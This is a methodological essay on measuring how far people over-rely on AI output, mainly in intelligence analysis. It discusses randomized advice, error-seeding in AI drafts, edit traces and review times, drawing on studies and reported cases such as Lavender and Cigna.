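Two of the questions were trick questions. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the attack, and the correct answer was "none". The other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without a release of gas, and a correct answer was "nothing". The AI search got both wrong. This was the experiment's best chance to measure overreliance, but Nitzl and colleagues do not report how many of the 14 participants who used the AI search repeated its wrong answers. They could have compared that number with the errors of the 15 who never saw those answers.

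The scores measure closeness to the opinions of seven experts, who could be wrong. Experts with similar training who read the same articles may make the same mistake, especially about an event on which governments disagree. Participants also could not earn extra marks for doing better than the experts. The AI group reached the experts' level on two items, and Nitzl and colleagues acknowledge that the group may have surpassed the experts without the scores showing it.

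The scores also do not measure reliance. A participant could match the experts by copying a correct answer from the AI, or by using its summaries to find the right article and then reading it carefully. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have needed records of the AI's output to each participant, what the participant opened and what the participant wrote. The experiment supports the narrower claim that, under time pressure, access to this tool brought students' answers closer to those of experts who had much more time.

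A future panel study should report how much its experts agree with one another. It should also give them no access to the AI, as Nitzl and colleagues did, because the AI could otherwise influence the answers used to score participants.

### Probabilities that contradict each other

Researchers can find some errors without knowing the right answer, because an analyst's probabilities must be consistent with each other. Suppose an analyst gives a 50% chance that a vehicle is a launcher, 30% that it is a crane truck and 20% that it is something else. The software then gives 80% for a launcher. She changes her first figure to 80% and leaves the others alone, so her probabilities now add up to 130%. She has adopted the software's number without working out what it implies for the other two.

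Incoherence of this kind is useful evidence of careless reliance, and reducing it can improve forecasts. Mandel and Barnes cite work by Karvetski and colleagues, who found this when they adjusted sets of related estimates to make them contradict each other less. But coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong, as when an analyst gives a crane truck a 90% chance of being a launcher and divides the other 10% among the alternatives. Checking coherence can therefore reveal errors in reasoning, but it can't show that the remaining judgments are right.

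### Ratings against the US analytic standards

American agencies also assess how well a report is argued, regardless of how events turn out. The standards are set by *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) lists nine that concern the analyst's craft, including describing the quality of sources, explaining uncertainty, separating evidence from assumptions and considering alternatives. ODNI turned the standards into a rating scale, which *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) describes because the document itself did not appear to be public. For most standards, raters choose a level from "poor" to "excellent".

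The ratings are useful only if different raters give the same report similar scores. In Melbourne, 15 people with experience of marking essays trained for two hours and then used a slightly adapted version of the scale to rate 64 reports about invented intelligence problems. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was only 0.37 for a single rater, so nearly two thirds of the variation in scores came from something other than differences between the reports. The correlation was 0.61 for the average of three raters, which is usually considered good, and 0.90 for the average of all 15.

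Leaving out the standard on visual information raised the figure for three raters to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters. A study that uses these ratings needs at least three raters for each report, and they should not know which reports involved AI. Three may be too few for real reports, which are harder to assess than invented ones.

Raters can also agree on scores that don't reflect the quality of a report's reasoning or the accuracy of its judgments. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (2018) identifies three assumptions behind the directive: that people can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning produces more accurate judgments. The Melbourne experiment tested the first. One of its raters complained that a report had scored very well without addressing the question. Even the item called "makes accurate judgments"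 recorded only whether a judgment was unclear, conditional or unconditional.

These ratings are especially weak as a measure of reliance, because a language model can produce many of the features that earn high marks. McMahon imagines an AI that summarises a surveillance report by saying that a suspect drove "evasively", when the report says only that he drove through stop lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street. An analyst who keeps the word has accepted the AI's interpretation as fact, but raters who see only her finished text cannot tell. Even if a study found that reports written with AI met the standards better, it would not show how much the analysts had checked.

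### Varying the advice at random

A researcher can measure influence without any answer key by giving different advice to different people on the same case. Suppose 100 analysts read the same file on a vehicle. Half of them, chosen at random, see software that gives an 80% chance of a launcher, and the others see 40%. The first group's average estimate is 68% and the second group's is 52%. Because the files were identical and chance decided who saw which advice, the advice probably caused the difference:

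**influence = difference between average judgments ÷ difference between pieces of advice**

Here the judgments differ by 16 points and the advice by 40, so the influence is 16/40, or 0.4. This is close to an average weight of advice, but the analysts didn't have to give a first estimate, so they had no earlier answer to defend. The researchers also don't have to mislead anyone if they can find two real models that disagree about the vehicle.

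An influence of 0.4 could still be too much or too little, so the researchers can also vary the quality of the evidence behind the advice. They tell half of each group that the software used a sharp image taken yesterday, and the other half that it used a blurred image taken three months ago.

| Image behind the advice | Average after advice of 80% | Average after advice of 40% | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
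| Sharp, taken yesterday | 72% | 48% | 0.6 |
| Blurred, three months old | 64% | 56% | 0.2 |

These analysts gave the advice much less weight when the evidence for it was poor. If the influence had been 0.4 in both rows, they would have been following the software regardless of the evidence. The researchers can conclude this without learning what the vehicle was, because an old, blurred image is weaker evidence either way.

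The figures are rough because each of the four groups has only 25 analysts. If individual estimates typically vary by 20 points around the average, each influence has a margin of error of about 0.28. A better design would give every analyst 20 files and vary the advice and the evidence separately on each.

Responding to the quality of evidence is a good sign, but it does not prove that analysts rely on the software the right amount. They might follow it too much in both rows. They might also respond to a meaningless signal, as the West Point cadets did when they switched more often for a "tested" source whose advice was no more accurate.

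Stastny and Lehner's study shows that a report can influence readers without making them more accurate. Analysts gave their own probabilities before and after reading each report. Of the 190 times they moved towards or away from the report's forecast, they moved towards it 153 times. Those 153 changes made their estimates more accurate in 72 cases and less accurate in 81. Of the 37 changes away from the forecast, 32 improved accuracy. Measuring only influence would have made it look as if the readers were using expert advice well. However, the reports came from human analysts, not AI, and 37 cases is a small sample.

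Researchers have also randomized whether people see advice when making real decisions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge decided whether to release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. An algorithm produced a recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it in about half, chosen at random.

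In Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 659 of 943 cases (69.9%) when it was hidden and in 716 of 948 (75.5%) when it was shown. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4. By the earlier formula for inferred acceptance, the judge accepted about 19% of the recommendations he or she would otherwise have decided against.

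### When outcomes are known for only some cases

Ben-Michael and colleagues wanted to find out whether that influence improved the judge's decisions, but they could see only some of the judge's mistakes. When the judge released someone on a signature, the researchers could see whether that person committed a new crime or missed a court date, but when the judge required cash bail, they could not see what the person would have done without it.

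Agencies face a similar gap. Suppose an agency sends an aircraft to take closer photographs whenever an analyst reports a launcher, but never checks the vehicles that analysts dismiss. It learns which reports were false, but not which launchers analysts missed. The agency gives analysts 2,000 images and shows them the software's label on a random half.

| | Label hidden | Label shown |
|---|---|---|
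| Images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reported as launchers | 300 | 340 |
| Confirmed as launchers | 200 | 230 |
| False reports | 100 | 110 |
| Missed launchers | *L* − 200 | *L* − 230 |

*L* is the unknown number of real launchers in each group. Because the agency divided the images at random, *L* should be about the same in both, and it cancels out when the agency subtracts one column from the other. Analysts who saw the labels missed 30 fewer launchers and made 10 more false reports, so they made 20 fewer errors in total. The agency knows this without knowing how many errors either group made. (The 2025 article misprints a sign in this step of the derivation, which Ben-Michael and colleagues had right in their 2024 preprint.)

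The agency may care more about one kind of error than the other, but in this example showing the labels is better unless a false report is more than three times as bad as a missed launcher. Chance is a bigger worry, because with 1,000 images in each group the margin of error is about 49 errors either way, and a reduction of 20 errors could easily be luck. The method needs many cases, so it suits software that labels vehicles every day better than an office that writes ten reports a year.

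The method also assumes that the label affects the outcome only through the analyst's decision, so whoever examines the closer photographs should not know how the software labeled the image. It further assumes that labels on some images do not change how analysts judge the others, which is doubtful if the same analysts see both kinds and learn from them. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to reduce a similar problem. Finally, the method defines a correct decision by what would happen if the judge released the person, and does not consider what would happen under cash bail. That definition works for identifying a vehicle, because the analyst's report does not change whether it is a launcher, but it is awkward for a warning, which may prevent the event it predicts.

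The agency can also estimate how the software would do alone, but only within a range. Suppose that, in the group with hidden labels, analysts reported 50 vehicles that the software had labelled as something else. The aircraft found that 20 were launchers and 30 were not, so the software would have made 10 fewer errors than the analysts on these vehicles. Analysts also dismissed 60 vehicles that the software had labelled as launchers, and nobody checked them. If all 60 were launchers, the software would have made 60 fewer errors, and if none were, it would have made 60 more. Overall, the software alone would have made between 70 fewer errors and 50 more.

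That range is too wide to be very useful. It would be narrower if analysts and software disagreed less often. Data from the group that saw the labels can also narrow it, because analysts in that group probably reported some vehicles they would otherwise have dismissed, and the aircraft then checked those vehicles.

In the bail cases, the ranges were narrow enough to be informative. The algorithm alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on more people than the judge did. Showing the judge its recommendations did not change the judge's error rate by a statistically significant amount, although the results come from interim data. Ben-Michael and colleagues also checked whether the judge was good at deciding when to override recommendations for cash bail. If so, seeing those recommendations should have led the judge to release fewer people who then got into trouble, without releasing fewer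 who stayed out of it. They found no clear sign that the judge was overriding the right recommendations.

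## Planting errors and tracking edits in machine-written drafts

A label on an image is either right or wrong, but a machine-written draft is usually right in most places and wrong in a few. Suppose an AI reads a file of reports on a missile brigade and writes this for the analyst:

> Four launchers arrived at the northern base on 14 March. One source reported the move, although he did not see the launchers himself. The brigade will probably stay until the exercise ends. An intercepted message suggests that the vehicles are decoys.

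An analyst might shorten the second sentence of a machine-written paragraph and send on the rest. If researchers score this as acceptance, she gets the same score as a colleague who never read the draft, and if they score it as rejection, she gets the same score as one who discarded it and started again. The switch fraction doesn't solve this problem, because it requires analysts to give their own answer before seeing the machine's, and few would write the whole paragraph themselves before looking at a draft meant to save them the work.

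In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) add that people can rely on a text at several levels. A reader may keep its facts but reject its argument, or agree with its argument but not do what it recommends. To measure this, they suggest recording how much of each part of the text people adopt and whether people check it. They also propose controlled studies with planted errors.

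A seeded error gives researchers a known answer for one passage. If they change "14 March" to "4 March", they know that the date is wrong, and they can look for it in the analyst's final text. They don't need to know whether the brigade will really stay until the exercise ends. The basic measure is:

**miss rate = seeded errors left in the final text ÷ all seeded errors**

This is the overreliance rate applied to chosen passages instead of labels.

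### Choosing the errors

Some planted text only tests whether a person has read the page. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, describes an example in Draft One, Axon's product for drafting police reports from body-camera audio. A department can set it to insert silly sentences at random, such as one about a flying squirrel entering the scene. An officer who deletes that sentence has read it, but may not have checked the report's account of what the suspect said.

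For analysts, the more useful errors are ones that would mislead a commander and that a careful reader could find in the file.

| Seeded error | Correct draft | Altered draft | Where the analyst could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | "One source reported the move" | "Two sources reported the move" | The file, which has only one such report |
| Dropped caveat | "although he did not see the launchers himself" | Clause removed | The source's report |
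| Changed probability word | "will probably stay" | "will almost certainly stay" | The assessment that the draft summarises |
| Wrong date | "14 March" | "4 March" | The date on the satellite image |
| Omitted contrary report | "An intercepted message suggests that the vehicles are decoys" | Sentence removed | The intercepted message, if she looks for it |

Changing "probably" to "almost certainly" alters only a couple of words, but under ICD 203 it raises the stated likelihood from 55–80% to 95–99%. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used a similar kind of error to test AI reviewers on scientific papers. In one example, a method that "performs comparably to prior methods" became one that "consistently surpasses all prior methods".

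An omitted report differs from other planted errors because nothing in the draft points to it. Williams (2026) makes this argument about AI-drafted legal documents in *From Process to Evidence*. A lawyer can look up a citation that is there, but can discover a missing one only by redoing the research. A study that removes contrary reports from the draft therefore has to give analysts the file and enough time to search it. Otherwise nearly everyone will miss the omission, and the result won't measure how careful they are.

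Leaving omissions out of the study would be worse, because they may be the most common fault. Physicians who gave feedback on 100 AI-written hospital summaries reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and invented material in only 2% (Stanford, 2026). The mix may differ in intelligence work, so an agency can check a hundred of its own tool's drafts against their sources before choosing which errors to plant.

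### Making them hard enough

Planted errors tend to be easier to catch than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve AI models reviewing computer-chip designs missed 28 of 504 real bugs, but only 9 of 504 bugs planted in the same designs. *RTLReviewBench* suggests this is because a planted bug changes one visible symbol, while a real one sits in code that a model generated to look right. The explanation would apply to human reviewers too, because a false sentence that a language model wrote fits the sentences around it, and one that a researcher pasted in may not.

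*Beyond Imitation* (2026) provides some evidence of the second problem. Human raters examined 50 contradictions that an AI had inserted into scientific papers. They found that 34% did not follow smoothly from the neighbouring text, while only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. An analyst might stop at a sentence because it fits badly with the text around it, and then discover that it is false.

The safest errors to plant are therefore the tool's own. Researchers can run the tool on old files, compare its drafts with the sources and save the errors they find for the study. If they have to write errors themselves, specialists should vet them, as in *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*. A trainee radiologist altered 100 reports, and board-certified radiologists decided together which errors to keep. The final set had 397 errors, or about four per report. That rate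 is fine for testing software but would soon make a human reviewer suspicious.

A pilot should check whether analysts can find each planted error and whether any miss it in an ordinary review. For the first check, the researchers give a few analysts the draft, the file and unlimited time, and tell them that one statement is wrong. If none of them can find the error, missing it in the main study wouldn't show a lack of care. For the second, other analysts review the same draft in the ordinary way. If all of them correct the error immediately, it can't distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones. Nobody from either group should take part in the main study.

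Detection rates can vary widely with the kind of error. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, planted wrong figures in AI-written briefs on companies' accounts and had another AI check them. When the wrong figure belonged to another company in the same brief, so that the number appeared twice, the checker caught 89%. For the other kinds, it caught between 44% and 67%. A study of analysts should report each kind separately, or a change in the mix of errors could be mistaken for a change in how well the analysts catch them.

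Researchers also need to record every alteration. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) recorded the location, original and altered wording, type, severity and correct answer for each of 150 errors in 30 documents. Someone other than the person who planted an error should confirm that it is one. If the source said the launchers arrived "overnight", changing their arrival from 14 March to 13 March may not be a mistake. In *RTLReviewBench*, most of the models appeared to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one generator until the researchers audited the simulations that supplied the correct answers.

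### Clean drafts and false alarms

An analyst who rewrites every sentence will remove most of the seeded errors, but also much that was true. Researchers can detect this by including drafts with no seeded errors. Error-free work is also important for judging AI reviewers, which in *RTLReviewBench* rejected about 22% of the correct designs, far more often than they missed bugs.

The best control is the same draft without the error, with analysts randomly assigned to one version or the other. Suppose the planted error is "almost certainly" where the correct wording is "probably", and 40% of analysts weaken "almost certainly" while 25% weaken "probably". Many analysts hedge out of habit, so only about 15 of the 40 percentage points are a response to the error. Without the clean version, researchers would credit analysts with catching the error 40% of the time.

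A draft with no planted errors usually still contains some mistakes that the AI made on its own. *When Does a Second Model Help?* scored every finding that matched no planted error as a false alarm, even when the reviewer had found a genuine defect. In a study of analysts, that rule would lower the scores of the most careful ones. Someone who does not know which drafts contain planted errors should check unexpected corrections against the file before anyone counts them as false alarms.

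### Keeping errors rare

If every third draft contains an invented source, analysts will start looking for invented sources. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when one image in a hundred did. A study with many seeded errors may therefore make analysts look more vigilant than they are at work.

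Testing analysts on rare errors takes a long time, though. With one seeded draft in 20, an analyst has to review 200 drafts to encounter ten errors, which takes eight working weeks at five drafts a day. A study that can't run that long should at least state its rate of seeded errors and compare it with how often the tool goes wrong in normal use.

What researchers tell participants about the tool may matter as much as its actual error rate. In Lijo's experiment, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. An AI checker let none through when its instructions gave the true rate, but left a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs when they gave the rate as 3%. Also instructing it to treat the tool's record as unverified made little difference. People may react less mechanically than a model whose instructions state the costs of each error. Even so, a study of analysts should publish the exact wording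 it used to describe the tool to them.

### Debriefing and keeping the text contained

Before analysts agree to take part, researchers should tell them that some of the drafts may have been altered, but not which ones or how. After taking part, each analyst should get a list of the alterations with the correct text alongside. Without this list, an analyst might remember an invented source months later and cite it.

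In the debriefing, researchers can also ask about errors that analysts left in. An analyst may have noticed "almost certainly", gone back to the evidence and decided that she agreed with the wording. Her final text would look the same as that of an analyst who didn't notice the phrase.

Altered drafts must never reach a real product. The simplest precaution is to use closed cases on a separate system that nobody can publish from, as *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* recommends for testing AI replies to patients. An agency that wants to plant errors in live work needs software that reveals and removes each one before the analyst can save or forward the text. Airports have used a similar system for decades.

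### Threat Image Projection at airports

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of thousands of bags, almost none of which contain a weapon. Threat Image Projection (TIP) adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, she sees a message that the threat was a projection, and if she lets the bag pass, she is shown what she missed. Managers can therefore measure detection rates during ordinary shifts, and screeners get feedback that they would rarely get from real bags.

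The system also has problems that a study of drafts would share. A screener sees too few projections in a short period for her score to be reliable. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommended pooling data over longer periods, using a large library of representative threats, and allowing for the difficulty of each image, which depends on the angle of the object and the clutter around it. With a small library, screeners come to recognise the pictures. Some may also notice that a projected gun looks out of place among the clothes, much as a reader may notice that a planted sentence doesn't follow from the one before.

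False alarms are also hard to score. The software records the gun it added but not what else is in the bag, so an alarm on a bag with no projection may be sensible. Projections also make screeners see threats much more often than they otherwise would. This probably helps keep them alert, but it may also make their detection rate for projections higher than it would be for real bombs without TIP.

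In April 2006, officials evacuated the security area at Atlanta's airport after a screener saw what looked like a bomb. It was a test image, but the software had failed to display the message identifying it as one. An agency that plants a false report of a launcher in a draft could have the same accident, and the report could spread more easily because a sentence is easier to copy into an email than an X-ray image.

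Organisations may also refuse to be tested in this way. Stanley quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that most police agencies had told the company they would not use its planted sentences. An intelligence agency's managers might also object to a tool that occasionally misleads their staff, even for a few seconds.

### Physicians reviewing drafted messages

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) used known errors to test how people review AI drafts under roughly normal conditions. In this small simulation, 20 practising primary-care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patients' messages and could edit each reply before "sending" it.

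Four of the replies were faulty. One misspelt the name of a medicine and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors in the AI drafts, and the physicians missed two thirds of the errors on average. Only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use. At least 17 of the 20 must therefore have agreed that the drafts were trustworthy after sending a patient at least one faulty reply.

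Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that between 35% and 45% of the physicians, or at most nine people, sent each faulty reply unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four edited the reply but left the error in. Judged by their edits alone, these physicians would have looked like attentive reviewers.

The sample is small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true miss rate among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. The study also had only four errors, and 22% of its drafts were faulty, which may be more than a physician would see in practice. If rarer errors are harder to spot, the miss rate at work could be higher. But it could also be lower, because the simulation involved no real patients and physicians might check drafts more carefully when a patient could be harmed.

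Radiologists did much better in a test by Gertz and colleagues, which *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarises. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors seeded in 200 reports, and attending physicians and trainees caught 80.0%. But they had been asked to find errors, including spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right, while Biro's physicians were answering patients. A study of analysts should follow Biro and give them an ordinary task, such as preparing a report, because asking them to find errors would measure a skill they may not use in their everyday work.

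Researchers can also use known errors to test whether a new display helps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes user studies in which people checked the work of AI agents and missed small but consequential mistakes. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, so they would have favoured it in a survey, but their decisions were hardly more accurate.

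### Measuring what people change

An edit trace can cover every draft an analyst handles, including the great majority with no planted error. Tracing edits requires the original draft, which some products discard. EFF, a digital-rights group, found that Draft One, an AI tool for drafting police reports, kept neither its first draft nor later versions, so nobody could tell which words in a report came from the officer. California has since passed a law, SB 524, that requires police to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report, according to the California State Senate.

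With both texts, researchers can calculate the normalised edit distance:

**normalised edit distance = words inserted, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the longer text**

The numerator is the smallest number of changes that turns the draft into the final text. A result of 0 means the two are identical, and 1 means nothing lines up. A companion measure is the share of the draft's words that remain in the final text.

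| Analyst's version | Edit distance | Draft words surviving | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The brigade will almost certainly move within two weeks." | 2/9 = 0.22 | 7/8 = 88% | Much more certain |
| "Within two weeks, the brigade will probably move." | 6/8 = 0.75 | 8/8 = 100% | Unchanged |
| "The brigade will probably not move within two weeks." | 1/9 = 0.11 | 8/8 = 100% | Reversed |

The smallest edit reverses the forecast, while the largest only rearranges it. Neither measure distinguishes corrections from changes made for taste. Both are still worth calculating because a computer can process thousands of drafts, and the results can show broad patterns, such as an office that has stopped making changes.

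**Claim survival** takes longer to measure but is closer to what matters. Researchers split the draft into claims and record whether the analyst kept, qualified, changed or deleted each one. "Four launchers arrived at the northern base on 14 March" contains at least three claims: the number, the place and the date. Two people should code a sample independently, without knowing which claims were planted, to check that they agree on what counts as a change.

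*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* includes a small example. One AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from the draft removed the claim, and the least experienced one kept it. (A single claim is not enough to show that experience made the difference.)

The same study found six omissions in its 50 AI drafts and compared them with the notes physicians had written by hand for those cases. In 21 of the 36 handwritten notes, the physician had left out the same item. Researchers studying analysts need this comparison before they attribute an omission to an AI draft. If most analysts working from the file alone would also leave out the intercepted message, its absence from a final report written with an AI draft is weak evidence that the analyst relied on the AI.

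**Sources opened** is a record of which documents the analyst consulted while reviewing the draft. It is better to record whether she opened the report that would expose the error than to count the documents, since she might open ten that have nothing to do with it. Lijo recorded this for the AI checker. In all 20 reviews where the checker looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. In all 16 where an error got through, it had never looked at such a line, so every miss was a failure to check. Telling an analyst to check more sources would not help if she had opened the right report and still missed the error.

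The log of opened reports can be misleading, because an analyst may open a report without reading it or know it so well that she doesn't need to open it.

### Lessons from translation and programming

Translators have been correcting machine output for much longer than analysts have. In *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) counted the edits needed to turn a machine translation into an acceptable one, then divided by the length of the acceptable version. Their measure counts moving a phrase as one edit, so the rearranged sentence about the brigade would score about 0.13 instead of 0.75. This makes it better for studying analysts who like to reorder sentences.

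The measure suits translation partly because editors are told to repair the text and otherwise leave it alone. Analysts get no such instruction, and many rewrite to match a house style or a supervisor's preferences. Researchers could ask analysts to make only necessary changes, but would then no longer be observing how they normally work.

Research on translators also gives a reason not to treat edits as a measure of thought. Krings (2001), in *Repairing Texts*, distinguished between the typing, the mental effort and the time that post-editing takes. A translator who puzzles over a sentence and decides that the machine was right leaves the same record of edits as one who never read it.

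Researchers who study programming tools also have to decide when to measure. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) studied GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. They recorded how many suggestions people accepted and whether the accepted code was still there, whole or mostly unchanged, at intervals from 30 seconds to ten minutes later. The acceptance rate matched programmers' own sense of their productivity better than the survival measures did, but neither kind of measure shows whether the code worked.

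A programmer may accept a suggestion because fixing it is quicker than typing from scratch, and an analyst may paste in a whole draft for the same reason. Researchers should therefore measure her reliance on the draft from the version she submits. They should save that version before her supervisor edits it, or they may credit her with the supervisor's corrections.

### What few edits or many edits can mean

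An analyst may leave a draft almost unchanged because it is excellent or because she hasn't read it, so the number of edits alone is not a reliable measure of quality. In a pilot at the hospital system NYU Langone, residents changed a smaller share of AI-written summaries than of physician-written ones, but the senior doctors who reviewed the summaries found more errors in the AI-written ones, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*.

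Heavy editing is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the draft was bad, that the analyst was thorough or that she disliked its style. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study which found that repairing an AI's reply may take physicians longer than writing one. It helps to sort the edits by type, as *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* did when it separated out changes to factual details such as names, dates and doses. For analysts, the equivalent would be changes to sources, dates, numbers and probability words.

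The edit trace also leaves out drafts that people never used. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals used 19.4% of the available AI drafts. If people mostly use the good drafts, those drafts will need few edits, and a tool could appear better than it is.

Seeded errors help to resolve the ambiguity, because they show what the analyst did when something definitely needed changing.

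| | Removes most seeded errors | Leaves most seeded errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Few other edits** | Probably checks the draft and finds little else to fix | Probably approves it without checking |
| **Many other edits** | Checks the facts and also rewrites | Improves the prose without checking the facts |

An edit count would be most misleading about the analyst in the bottom right. Some of Biro's physicians behaved this way. Conversely, an agency that saw only a low edit count might send the analyst in the top left on a course about automation bias that she doesn't need.

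### Ten seeded drafts

Suppose an analyst reviews 200 drafts. Ten of them contain one seeded error each, with two errors of each type in the earlier table. If she leaves six of the ten errors in her final texts, her miss rate is 60%.

To find out how uncertain this is, researchers can use the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than the usual margin of error. With *p* for the miss rate, *n* for the number of seeded errors and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

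**interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

For 6 missed out of 10, this gives an interval of 31% to 83%, so she may miss anywhere from about a third of such errors to more than four fifths. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) used the same method for an AI that caught 10 of 12 planted defects in computer programs, a detection rate of 83% with an interval of 55% to 95%.

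Ten seeded errors are too few to rank analysts. If one analyst misses six of ten and a colleague misses three, the colleague looks more careful. But even if both had the same 45% chance of missing each error, a gap of three or more would occur about a quarter of the time. If the first analyst missed 60% of 40 seeded errors instead, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would narrow to between 45% and 74%. With one error in every 20th draft, seeding 40 errors would take 800 drafts.

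The details are still useful as leads. Suppose she caught both invented sources, one wrong date and one changed probability word, but missed both dropped caveats and both omitted reports. She may be checking what the draft says but seldom looking for what it leaves out. The log might also show that in four of the six misses she never opened the document that would have exposed the error. Two errors of each type are too few to establish a pattern, but the researchers can ask her about it in the debriefing and plant more omissions in the next study.

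An agency can get a firmer answer about a group. If 20 analysts each review ten seeded drafts, it has 200 results, although they contain less information than 200 unrelated ones. An analyst who never opens sources will miss several errors for the same reason, and everybody may catch an error that is poorly hidden. The calculation has to allow for both effects, for example with a statistical model that has separate terms for analysts and errors. Testing 20 analysts on ten errors each will usually reveal more about the group than testing two analysts on 100 each, because two people may be unusual.

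## Using review time to detect approval without scrutiny

When an analyst approves a machine-written draft unchanged, her review time may help show whether she checked it. Review time is the time from when a recommendation appears to when the person decides on it. Most software already records both moments, so an agency can measure review time for every decision, including those with no known right answer.

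If a proper check takes at least a minute and an analyst approves the draft after four seconds, she did not do the check in those four seconds. She may still have scrutinized the draft if some of the steps were unnecessary or if she did them before the clock started. A long review time does not show that she checked the draft, since she could have spent ten minutes reading carefully or talking on the phone.

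### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known review time in intelligence work comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call into software the Israeli military used in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The officers knew that the system made errors in about 10% of cases.

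The officer quoted in Common Dreams (2024) reported handling dozens of targets a day. At 20 seconds each, even 90 targets would take half an hour. The officer may have had other duties, but the number of targets does not by itself explain the speed. The checks seem to have been quick because they involved so little.

Twenty seconds may well be enough to establish that someone is male, but it is far too short to find out whether a man on the list belonged to a militant group. That requires reading intelligence about him, and most people read about 80 words in 20 seconds. The officer's description of the check is therefore as much evidence of rubber-stamping as the time it took.

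Others dispute that description, and Fortune (2024) noted that the sources were unnamed and that it could not verify their accounts. In its reply to the Guardian, the Israeli military (IDF) called Lavender "simply a database" and said its directives require analysts to conduct independent examinations. A longer IDF statement (2024), updated in October 2026, adds that an authorised officer must approve each target an analyst identifies, and that nobody may identify a target from the database alone. An officer may have broken these rules or worked under looser ones. Neither document gives review times.

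The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the military's systems and reported in December 2024 that analysts took from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel, a related system. Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation in a footnote that calls the seconds-per-target account "likely incorrect". But the Post also reported that the military had reduced the human-derived intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two items to one, and that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. The reported times contradict 20 seconds as a general figure, but the practice of confirming only that the target was male matches what Abraham's officer described. Practice probably varied between units and over time.

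*NAZA*, a film Abraham co-directed, revived the dispute in September 2026. In i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026), a military official objects that targeting has seven stages and that the film's interviewees worked only in the first. According to the official, a separate intelligence officer verifies the material in the second stage, and lawyers and commanders then review the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* notes that even in the 2024 investigation, a source said a bombing remained "subject to an examination of collateral damage" after the brief human check.

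The official is right that the time spent at one stage does not measure the total scrutiny a target receives. But a later stage makes up for a hurried one only if it repeats the same check. Estimating how many civilians a strike would harm does not test whether the target is a militant. The verifying officer could test that by going back to the sources, but the military has not published how long that stage took either. In October 2026 it said that AI "has never independently selected targets" (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*), which could be true even if a person approved each target in 20 seconds.

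### An average of 1.2 seconds per claim

The evidence about the American health insurer Cigna comes from company records instead of an officer's memory. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims in which the test or treatment did not match a list of accepted diagnoses, and doctors then signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said it takes "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a ..."

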